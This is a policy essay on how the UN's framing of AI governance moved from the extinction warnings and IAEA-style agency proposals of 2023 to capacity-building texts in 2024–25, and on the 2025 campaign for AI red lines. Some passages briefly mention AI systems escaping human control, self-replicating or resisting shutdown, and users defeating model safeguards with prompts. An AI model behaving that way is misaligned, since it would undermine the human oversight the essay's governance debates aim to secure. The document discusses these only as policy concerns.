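# How the United Nations' framing of AI governance moved from risk alarm in 2023 to development, and how far safety has returned

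## 2023: warnings of extinction and the idea of an atomic-style agency

The United Nations (UN) has shifted its emphasis on artificial intelligence (AI) twice in under four years. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres repeated warnings that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and he welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2024 and 2025 member states negotiated texts that put access, training and a fair share of the benefits first. In the autumn of 2026 the fear that humans might lose control of AI systems returned to the UN's agenda, alongside the demand for a share of the benefits.

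In a risk framing, the main purpose of AI governance is to prevent severe harm, up to human extinction. In a development framing (also called an inclusion framing), the main purpose is to secure access, capacity and a fair share of the benefits, above all for poorer countries. Almost all diplomats use both, so it matters which purpose they put first and what governments then do about it.

The UN Secretary-General runs the organisation's staff. He can speak, appoint advisers, propose texts and bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, but he can't make law, and his speeches don't bind any state. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, though it can set up new UN bodies and it approves the UN's budget. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (Britain, China, France, Russia and the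 United States) have permanent seats and a veto. On peace and security, it can take decisions that every member state must carry out.

A change of vocabulary is not enough to show a real change of framing. The evidence also has to include who is speaking, what a text asks for, what bodies it creates, and what money follows. A new intergovernmental body or fund is stronger evidence than a speech, because the body needs votes and the fund needs contributors.

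### The warnings of May and June

The idea of an atomic-style agency reached the UN from the AI industry, among other places. On 22 May 2023 three founders of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post on AI systems far more capable than any yet built. They argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for such systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and not regulate weaker systems. They did not propose that it help poorer countries gain access to the technology.

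The extinction statement, a single sentence, came eight days later. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

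Guterres took this up on 12 June, at a press conference about online hate speech and disinformation. He said the alarm over generative AI was "deafening", and loudest from the people who had designed it. They had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, he said, and "we must take those warnings seriously". The United Nations' transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, shows that he immediately warned that generative AI must not distract anyone from the damage digital technology was already doing. He was repeating other people's estimate of the danger. When a reporter pressed him, he described his own worry as the loss of human agency, which might end in "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

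Guterres mildly endorsed an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but only in answer to a question, saying he would be "favourable to the idea". He liked the IAEA's solid base of knowledge and the fact that it had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Asked how he pictured the new body, he gave no design and pointed out that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create it.

### What the atomic agency does, and whether AI could have one

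Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. Its safeguards, the checks that keep civil nuclear programmes from feeding weapons programmes, work roughly like this:

1. The agency develops common standards, and a state accepts them by signing a safeguards agreement.
2. The state declares its nuclear material and activities.
3. Inspectors check the declaration. As the IAEA describes the work, they compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, verify the stock, take environmental samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Under an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, they can in some cases enter a building at two hours' notice. The work runs in a yearly cycle, set out in the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, which ends with the agency's conclusions about whether states have kept their obligations.
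4. If a state has broken the rules, the agency's Board of Governors must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The procedure is still in use: IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) describes a vote of 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September 2026.

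The IAEA's statute also requires it to spread the benefits of its work across the world, taking account of the special needs of "under-developed areas". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this combination of inspection and sharing a dual mandate, and wants an AI agency to copy it by sharing skills and computing power as well as policing safety. The IAEA analogy was therefore never only about risk, which matters for the UN's later shift to development, although OpenAI's founders had left out the sharing of benefits when they proposed inspections.

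Many specialists doubted from the start that nuclear-style inspections would work for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure and detect even in tiny traces. AI is general-purpose software that people can copy. As of June 2023, they also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone after Hiroshima knew what a nuclear bomb did. They preferred other models, including the US Food and Drug Administration for product approval and the UN's climate science panel for evidence.

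The usual reply is that inspectors could monitor the hardware. A thief can carry off a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, on a disk, but producing them takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips. Belfield calculates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times the computing power that went into OpenAI's GPT-4, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export-control list has six to 59 manufacturers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines tools for inspectors, including chips that report on their own use, audits of data centres, and satellite and energy data to find hidden data centres.

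I've no quarrel with that as far as it goes, a sceptic might answer, but it covers only one stage.

 

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that even supporters of hardware controls concede two limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and the release of a finished model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Inspection would also be intrusive, since many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) need substantial access to data centres, which states and companies guard closely. Judging what a model can do is also harder than counting chips. An inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that checking a system's capabilities takes an inspector as capable as the inspected.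 An agency could plausibly learn that a giant training run was under way, but it could do much less about a model already copied onto thousands of hard drives.

### The Security Council's first debate

Guterres conceded part of this himself on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened as that month's president. He said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace", and that private companies lead the field to a degree rarely seen in other strategic technologies. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he repeated the developers' warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He also widened the June idea, welcoming calls for a new UN entity with three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for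 air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He first said the entity would help countries get the most out of AI, and then that it would reduce the risks and run whatever monitoring states agreed on.

Two outside experts spoke after him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that governments could not leave AI to a handful of companies. He worried about misuse, for instance in making biological weapons, and about systems that even their builders do not understand. But he did not ask for an agency. He said there were no agreed ways to test the most advanced systems, and that regulation that began with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements would fail. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that in his personal view AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that it might take decades to find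 a way to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people. He suggested a Council working group.

The governments were more guarded. Britain spoke of immense gains as well as dangers and announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. The United States wanted a balance between benefits and risks, and pointed to voluntary guidelines at home and a proposed declaration on military AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used strong safety language, saying humans must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also called equal access for developing countries crucial and attacked the "exclusive small clubs" of states seeking technological dominance. He said China would "continue to prioritize development" in AI while maintaining common security.

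Russia opposed the effort most strongly. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that AI belonged in the Security Council at all. He also spoke at length about inequality, saying that 89 per cent of Europeans had internet access, against 25 per cent of people in low-income countries. He then argued that states should lead in regulating AI and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. The figures were relevant, but he used them to lead up to rejecting international oversight, so a government that speaks of inclusion may still oppose such oversight.

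Developing countries disagreed about how to govern AI. Mozambique came closest to combining the risk and development framings. Its minister proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, and he asked advanced countries to share their technological knowledge because data, computing power and electricity are unevenly spread. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework. Brazil's ambassador warned against treating AI too much as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana also wanted the wider membership to lead. The United Arab Emirates, which is richer than any of these countries, argued that emerging countries needed light and flexible rules.

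None of the fifteen members discussed the IAEA by name. The meeting ended after a little over two hours without a decision and changed nothing in the UN's texts, bodies or funding. But China and several developing countries were already calling for access and representation alongside safety in July 2023, well before those two demands became the leading themes of the UN's negotiated texts.

### An advisory body in New York, a summit at Bletchley

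Guterres could create a group of advisers without a vote, and on 26 October 2023 he launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members. They served in a personal capacity, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists among them the head of a Moscow university's AI centre and the Emirati minister for AI. Euronews (2023) reported that preliminary recommendations were due by the end of the year and final ones by the summer of 2024, ahead of a UN summit that September.

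His tone had changed since June, when he told reporters to take the extinction warnings seriously. The launch speech, in the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, began with what AI could do for public services and for developing economies, which might skip outdated technologies. He said AI could help rescue the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, if poorer countries had access to it, but he worried that a few companies and countries held most of the expertise. He spoke of the dangers of disinformation, bias, surveillance and threats to democracy, but set the extinction warnings aside, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". He still asked the new body for a shared understanding of risks, along with advice on international governance and on using AI to speed up the Goals. He named no budget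 for it.

Meanwhile, governments were taking up the risk framing outside the UN. On the day of the launch, as Verdict noted, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. On 1 and 2 November his government held its summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating governments, including China's, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also welcomed help for developing countries to build their AI capacity, but the meeting was mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI.

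Only 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only signatories from Africa, which has 54 seats in the General Assembly.

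## 2024: how development came to lead the UN's texts

Every government absent from the Bletchley summit had a vote in the UN General Assembly, which took up AI in 2024. The Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States in March and another led by China in July. In September, the Secretary-General's expert advisers published their final report, and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. All four documents emphasized capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and oversee AI.

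### The American resolution and the Chinese one

The American text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its full title ends with "for sustainable development", so even the United States presented safe AI as a way to reach development goals. Fifty-five states, ten of them African, sponsored the draft of 11 March. By the time the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, the United States had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

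The Assembly first resolved to close digital divides and called on governments to help poorer countries with infrastructure, computing resources, finance and technology transfer. But the longest paragraph is about safeguards. In it, states encouraged one another to identify and reduce risks before an AI system goes into use, to let outsiders report flaws and incidents, and to support labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. They also called on each other to stop using any system that cannot comply with human rights law, which is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition. Dark Reading's *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* pointed out that the resolution required nothing of anyone.

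On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Assembly encouraged richer states to pay for more technical assistance, run training courses, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the technology's owner refuse. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China had an obvious interest in that line because it could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, though the US resolution contains a version of it too.

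The Chinese resolution has much less on safety. States agreed that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and that governments should act against racism and other algorithmic bias. The text does not mention testing before release, reporting incidents or withdrawing dangerous systems. The only firm follow-up was a request that the Secretary-General report on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity, "within existing resources". Neither resolution created a body or a fund, and both excluded military AI.

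A count of five terms in the two texts, titles included, gives this:

| Term | 78/265, US-led (8 pages) | 78/311, China-led (5 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| existential | 0 | 0 |
| risk, risks | 9 | 4 |
| capacity-building | 5 | 22 |
| developing countries | 19 | 17 |

The zeros are the most informative figures, because both words were in wide use by then but neither appears in any of the texts. The increase from five to 22 also reflects a difference in subject rather than length, since the Chinese resolution is the shorter of the two.

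The nine uses of "risk" in the American text concern such things as human rights, accidents and ordinary risk management, and none refers to human extinction. A paragraph can also describe a safeguard without using the word, as the one on reporting incidents does. The American text uses "developing countries" slightly more often than the Chinese one, which is unexpected if the United States is seen as the champion of safety and China as the champion of development. Because both texts date from 2024, the table can't show a change since 2023.

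### The Advisory Body decides against an agency

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, the 39 experts whom Guterres had appointed in October 2023, published an interim report on 21 December. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, noted that its thirty pages came out only two months after the body was formed. At the centre of the report, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), was a proposal for seven functions that international governance should carry out. The experts later ranked them by how much institutional power each would need, from least to most:

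1. scanning for new developments and building scientific consensus
2. making national approaches compatible with each other and with international norms
3. mediating between standards, safety rules and risk management frameworks
4. easing development and use, including liability rules and cross-border testing of models
5. cooperating on data, computing power and talent for the Sustainable Development Goals
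6. reporting and peer review
7. setting norms, checking compliance and holding violators accountable

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in September. The report also has seven items, but they are recommendations, and they cluster at the weaker end of the scale. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and an exchange for technical standards. To share the benefits of AI, it proposed a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for AI training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the rest. The closest it came to compliance checks was suggesting that states might voluntarily share news of serious AI incidents at the dialogue.

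The fund was the most expensive proposal. The Advisory Body estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions such as computing time. That was less than one per cent of private AI investment in 2023, but very large compared with similar UN funds. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023 from about 16 donors. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017.

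The report's best-known figure counts which countries take part in AI governance. It covers seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and a statement by the G7 (seven large industrial democracies). Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 were party to none, including 48 of Africa's 54 states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. All 29 in the Western group were party to at least one. The choice of initiatives skews the result, because several have limited membership and the count excludes regional bodies and the UN's own texts. Still, the 118 governments had little reason to think that anyone else was negotiating AI rules on their behalf.

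The same report contains a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, which the UN technology envoy's office ran in May 2024. The office asked how worried they were that various harms would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. Damage to the information people rely on came top, with 78 per cent concerned or very concerned, followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict (75 per cent) and inequality from concentrated control of the technology (74 per cent). Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, including loss of human control, came thirteenth out of fourteen, at 42 per cent.

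The ranking covers only the next 18 months, so it is weaker support for putting inequality ahead of loss of control than it appears. People who fear losing control of AI often have a longer period in mind, and a low score here is compatible with serious concern about 2030. The organisers found participants through their own networks and referrals, which is a sensible way to reach busy specialists in 68 countries but does not give a random sample. Even so, 42 per cent is a large share of experts to be worried about autonomous systems within 18 months.

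Guterres's terms of reference for the Advisory Body allowed its second report to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The members considered the idea but decided against recommending one. They had heard in consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that treaty obligations would have to come first. Member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year, and they saw much the same limits in the IAEA analogy as sceptics had in 2023.

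They did say they might change their minds if faced with the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, contain or trace to a person, company or state, or with signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that a response may come too late if it waits for the threat to emerge. They proposed that scientists keep watch and that member states make any decision.

### The Global Digital Compact

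On 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The wording of its fifth and last objective, on AI, had softened during the negotiations. In the 15 May draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the aim was to "strengthen" international governance of emerging technologies, including AI. In the 11 July draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), it was to "enhance" international governance of AI.

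The ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* describes what states agreed to do under that heading. They committed to assess the future direction of AI and to make their approaches to governing it compatible. They also committed to help developing countries acquire, build, use and govern AI systems, and to promote transparency and "robust human oversight". Finally, they agreed to establish a scientific panel within the UN. The Assembly set up the panel the following year, together with a yearly dialogue.

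The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* acknowledges severe risk slightly more than the two resolutions do. Its opening pages mention "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", but its commitments include no threshold, inspection or prohibition to address them. Like the resolutions, the Compact covers only non-military technology. The agreed texts therefore left out autonomous weapons, the one area where a majority of governments already wanted binding rules. The Advisory Body had just counted 120 governments in favour of a treaty on these weapons and urged states to negotiate one by 2026.

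### Why development came first

The simplest explanation for the change is that the General Assembly, where developing countries hold a majority, began writing texts on AI in 2024. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate jointly, already had that majority in 2023, but the Assembly was not yet writing texts on AI. The bloc's members had been largely absent from the other AI forums and wanted the technology as well as a say in it.

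The UN was also writing its texts by consensus, which favours provisions that no government will oppose. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes a text that grew vaguer with each revision so that diplomats could secure broad agreement. The Compact still nearly failed. More than ten states objected to it under the UN's silence procedure, which treats a draft as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline, and Russia tried to amend the whole Pact at the opening of the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. A clause on inspecting data centres would probably not have won agreement under this process.

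The need for consensus explains why the texts were vague better than it explains why they turned to development, though, because it weakened the development language too. The 26 June draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) still had a sentence in its second paragraph on "means of implementation", the UN's term for support such as money and technology transfer, but the adopted version of that paragraph does not. States could easily agree on training and access partly because they did not have to specify who would pay.

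Competition between the United States and China also helped bring development to the front of the UN's texts. Each country brought the General Assembly a resolution with "development" or "capacity-building" in its title, and each resolution drew well over a hundred co-sponsors. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) presented the Chinese resolution, which followed four rounds of consultations, as an example of Chinese leadership. China later co-hosted the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* (UN Web TV) with Zambia, which had been one of the first sponsors of the American draft.

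All of this is consistent with a contest for the votes of poorer countries, but it doesn't prove there was one. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and a government may sponsor a resolution because it agrees with it. China also co-sponsored the American text, which suggests that the contest, if there was one, was not very bitter.

Another part of the answer is that the governments most worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had a separate forum. After Bletchley they met again in Seoul in May 2024, by invitation, where they did not have to persuade more than a hundred other states. The Advisory Body more or less accepted this division of labour when it suggested that a UN panel build on the scientific report on advanced AI that Britain had commissioned. If this is right, concern about severe risk had moved from the UN to the summits without weakening. This does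 not explain why none of those governments also pressed the subject in the Assembly, since attending the summits did not stop them from proposing amendments there.

Finally, critics of the extinction warnings argued that they drew attention away from inequality and the harms AI was already causing. The Advisory Body included people from both sides, such as Jaan Tallinn, who has funded research on existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, known for her work on bias in AI datasets. Its report leaned towards the critics, calling a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and proposing to start from who is vulnerable. When its survey asked experts which groups they feared for most, they named the "global South" more often than any other. But concern about present harms is still concern about risk, and on its own it would have led to more resolutions about surveillance and discrimination. Resolution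 78/311 has less on both than the American text before it.

The change of venue and the consensus rule explain most of the shift. Together they can explain why the words "catastrophic" and "existential" disappeared, and why so little funding came in their place. The rivalry and the critics help to explain why development became the focus instead.

### Speeches of 2023, texts of 2024

There is good reason to doubt that the UN's framing shifted, as all these explanations assume. The usual evidence compares speeches from 2023 with negotiated texts from 2024, and speeches are nearly always more dramatic. When ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield introduced the American resolution, 78/265, in March 2024, she said that AI "poses existential, universal challenges", as quoted in SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The word "existential" does not appear in the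 resolution, and her example was deepfakes in political debate. Someone who read only her speech could conclude that alarm was still rising at the UN in 2024. If the Assembly had negotiated a resolution in July 2023, when China and several developing countries were already asking for access and representation, it might well have looked like 78/265.

Guterres's emphasis changed between June 2023 and the launch of the final report, but mostly by October 2023, before any of these texts existed. In June 2023 he told reporters to take warnings of an existential threat seriously. In his video for the report's launch, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he spoke of "immediate and long-term risks, including to human rights" and of power concentrated in a few countries and companies.

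The Bletchley Declaration was also a negotiated text, with China among its signatories, and it contained the word "catastrophic". So negotiation doesn't always remove such language, though it did in the General Assembly, which had 193 members and a different agenda.

The objection holds for governments, which had never collectively agreed on a UN text that put risk first and so had none to abandon in 2024. It is weaker for the Secretary-General and his advisers, who considered an agency in 2023 and postponed the idea a year later.

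### Whether capacity is a form of safety

Supporters of the 2024 texts could fairly object to treating development and safety as alternatives. The Advisory Body argued that AI rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom, and that a future red line (an outright prohibition) would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted it. A government with no AI specialists can't detect a dangerous system or judge a warning about one, and governments have little reason to enforce an arrangement that gives them nothing. The IAEA's dual mandate of inspection and sharing rests on this principle. On this view, the proposed fund was partly a safety measure, and its listed uses included testing tools and safety research.

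Unlike the nuclear bargain, which exchanged help for safeguards, the 2024 texts promised help (without much money) and asked for no safeguards in return. Some safety problems also don't need 193 governments to address them. As the Advisory Body itself noted, the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to build even as older ones get cheaper, which leaves the frontier to a few rich companies. A limit on the largest training runs would depend mainly on the countries that host them, above all the United States and China. Training officials in a hundred other countries may be worth doing for its own sake, but it would not slow those companies down, and the diplomats who spent 2024 negotiating capacity-building were not working on limits.

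The case for global governance is stronger once a model is in circulation, when people anywhere can copy and misuse it, than before, when only a handful of governments could intervene. Critics who say development displaced safety would have to show that states were ready to act on severe risk at the UN in 2024 and that the development agenda hindered them. The Advisory Body found little support among member states for a new agency, which suggests that they were not ready.

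## August 2025 to July 2026: the Panel, the first Dialogue and the call for red lines

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue about governing it, but did not settle who would sit on the panel or what the dialogue should achieve. They negotiated those points from January 2025 until 26 August, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

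### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning...* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write an annual report assessing existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and they can also write shorter briefs on particular themes when they see a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may tell governments that a danger is growing but not what to do about it. The Panel has no power to inspect companies or demand data from them.

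After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It has seven themes:

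- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity gaps
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety comes first in this list, but the purpose of the discussions, stated in the sentence introducing the list, is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. On a strict reading, even a session on safety should serve development. The capacity theme is by far the longest and covers access to applications and high-performance computing in developing countries. In a later paragraph, UN agencies are asked to use the work of both bodies in their training and assistance, but there is no similar paragraph for safety. The word "risks" appears once in the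 whole text and "capacity-building" three times, while "catastrophic" and "existential" are absent, as they were from the resolutions of 2024.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. During the talks, Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, objected to this limit in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because many systems have both civilian and military uses and might fall outside the bodies' remit. The resolution provided no new money, so the UN Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", and any further funding depends on voluntary donations.

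### What changed in the bargaining

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Their starting point, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), summarised what states had asked for by 28 February. At that stage the Panel was also meant to scan the horizon and "offer early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies, and to start its own research on gaps in capacity, but both tasks were later dropped.

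The first full draft proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly. Commenting on this draft, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research (ICC, 2025). The final text confines the Panel to existing research, though other parties may have wanted this too. By 15 May, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the negotiators had replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. A separate appointment committee would choose its members, and a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would meet twice a year. Within three weeks, the negotiators dropped the Plenary and the appointment committee.

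The later drafts show movement on two other points, the Dialogue's work on capacity and the text that governments would eventually agree:

| Text (2025) | Capacity in the Dialogue's themes | What governments would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | existing programmes and gaps | a declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| 4 June | the words "capacity gaps" | a chapter in the review of the Compact |
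| 24 June | gaps, access to applications, high-performance computing | a resolution before that review |
| 17 July | as on 24 June | a negotiated declaration |
| 26 August | as on 24 June | consultations on "common understandings" |

The capacity theme probably expanded because the Group of 77 and China objected to the draft. In the UN draft of 4 June 2025, the theme consisted of two words. By the middle of the month, Global Partners Digital reported, the bloc had said it could not support the text and wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and laws. The UN draft of 24 June expanded the theme to 41 words and added the paragraph on UN agencies. The timing doesn't prove that the objection caused the change, but it is better evidence of the bloc's influence than anything from the 2024 negotiations, where the argument rests mostly on the general pattern of votes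 and sponsors.

The early-warning task was already missing from the first full draft, well before the bloc objected in June, so its removal is not evidence that capacity pushed safety out. The loss may also matter less than it seems, since the Panel can write a brief on any urgent subject it chooses.

The promise of an agreed text weakened at the end of the drafting. The UN draft of 17 July still provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and a Spanish colleague, wrote to states that day, giving them until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde 2025). In August, consultations replaced the negotiations. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold them in 2027 as an input to the review of the Compact.

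Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the adoption, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded robust capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. According to the UN meeting summary, the United States forced a vote that morning on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could also have forced a vote on the AI text but chose not to.

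### The call for red lines

Four weeks later, campaigners asked governments for much more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning outright bans on certain AI uses and behaviours, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the call.

More than 200 people had signed when the campaign launched on 22 September 2025, and the total later passed 300. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, were among them. Other signatories included former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist and several senior Chinese academics, including Zeng Yi, who had addressed the Security Council in 2023. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of Google DeepMind and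 Anthropic had also joined, and predicted an "uphill battle" to turn the words into action.

The campaign's examples of red lines on how AI is used include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and systems that pass themselves off as human. Its examples on how AI behaves include systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that nobody can shut down immediately if control is lost. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. For enforcement, it suggests a treaty, national regulators and perhaps a verification body modelled on the IAEA, an idea the UN's advisers had declined to recommend a year earlier.

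Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the call for leaving the details to governments, which is "kinda the hard part". The criticism is partly fair, since "significantly improve themselves" is a matter of degree and AI was already impersonating people when the campaign began. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together. A post by supporters on the OECD's AI site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes how to do this. Regulators mark some behaviour as clearly acceptable and some as clearly forbidden, then narrow the grey area case by case. This suits self-replication, which involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system may gather resources for a harmless purpose. A limit can also work even if it is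 partly arbitrary, as speed limits are.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. The same supporters acknowledge that developers of current large language models probably can't prove that their systems won't cross a given line. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. The supporters would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do with the operator of a new plant. A developer who couldn't meet it would have to redesign the system.

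That is coherent but demanding. Applied strictly, the test could keep most of today's leading models off the market. The campaign also presents red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states could agree, and a rule with that effect would not fit that description. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits far better, because it restricts what a government does and the United States and China have already accepted the principle.

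The organisers hoped that the Panel would write a brief on red lines and that the Dialogue would define a set of them in Geneva in July 2026. A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement could then open treaty talks by the end of the year. Resolution 79/325 was a poor fit for this plan because the Panel can't prescribe, neither body can discuss military AI, and the first Dialogue was to end only in a summary by its co-chairs. The campaign's own account of its progress to mid-2026 lists contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, six workshops in five countries, and a working group in a UNESCO civil-society network, but no negotiation between governments.

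### The Security Council and the American refusal

The Security Council did discuss military AI, in a high-level debate that South Korea's president chaired two days after the campaign's launch. Guterres came close to proposing red lines himself when he asked for a binding agreement by the following year to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. Bengio then told the Council about the campaign.

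These details come from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's lead organisers, who concluded that almost all Council members favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines". That category is broad, and he had an interest in the result. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes more disagreement, with some members wanting centralised governance and others preferring to leave it to each country.

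Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the meeting that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. Eighteen months earlier, the United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution. Its refusal weakened any plan for UN safety rules because the country hosts most of the leading AI developers. It was just as awkward for supporters of a larger UN role in development.

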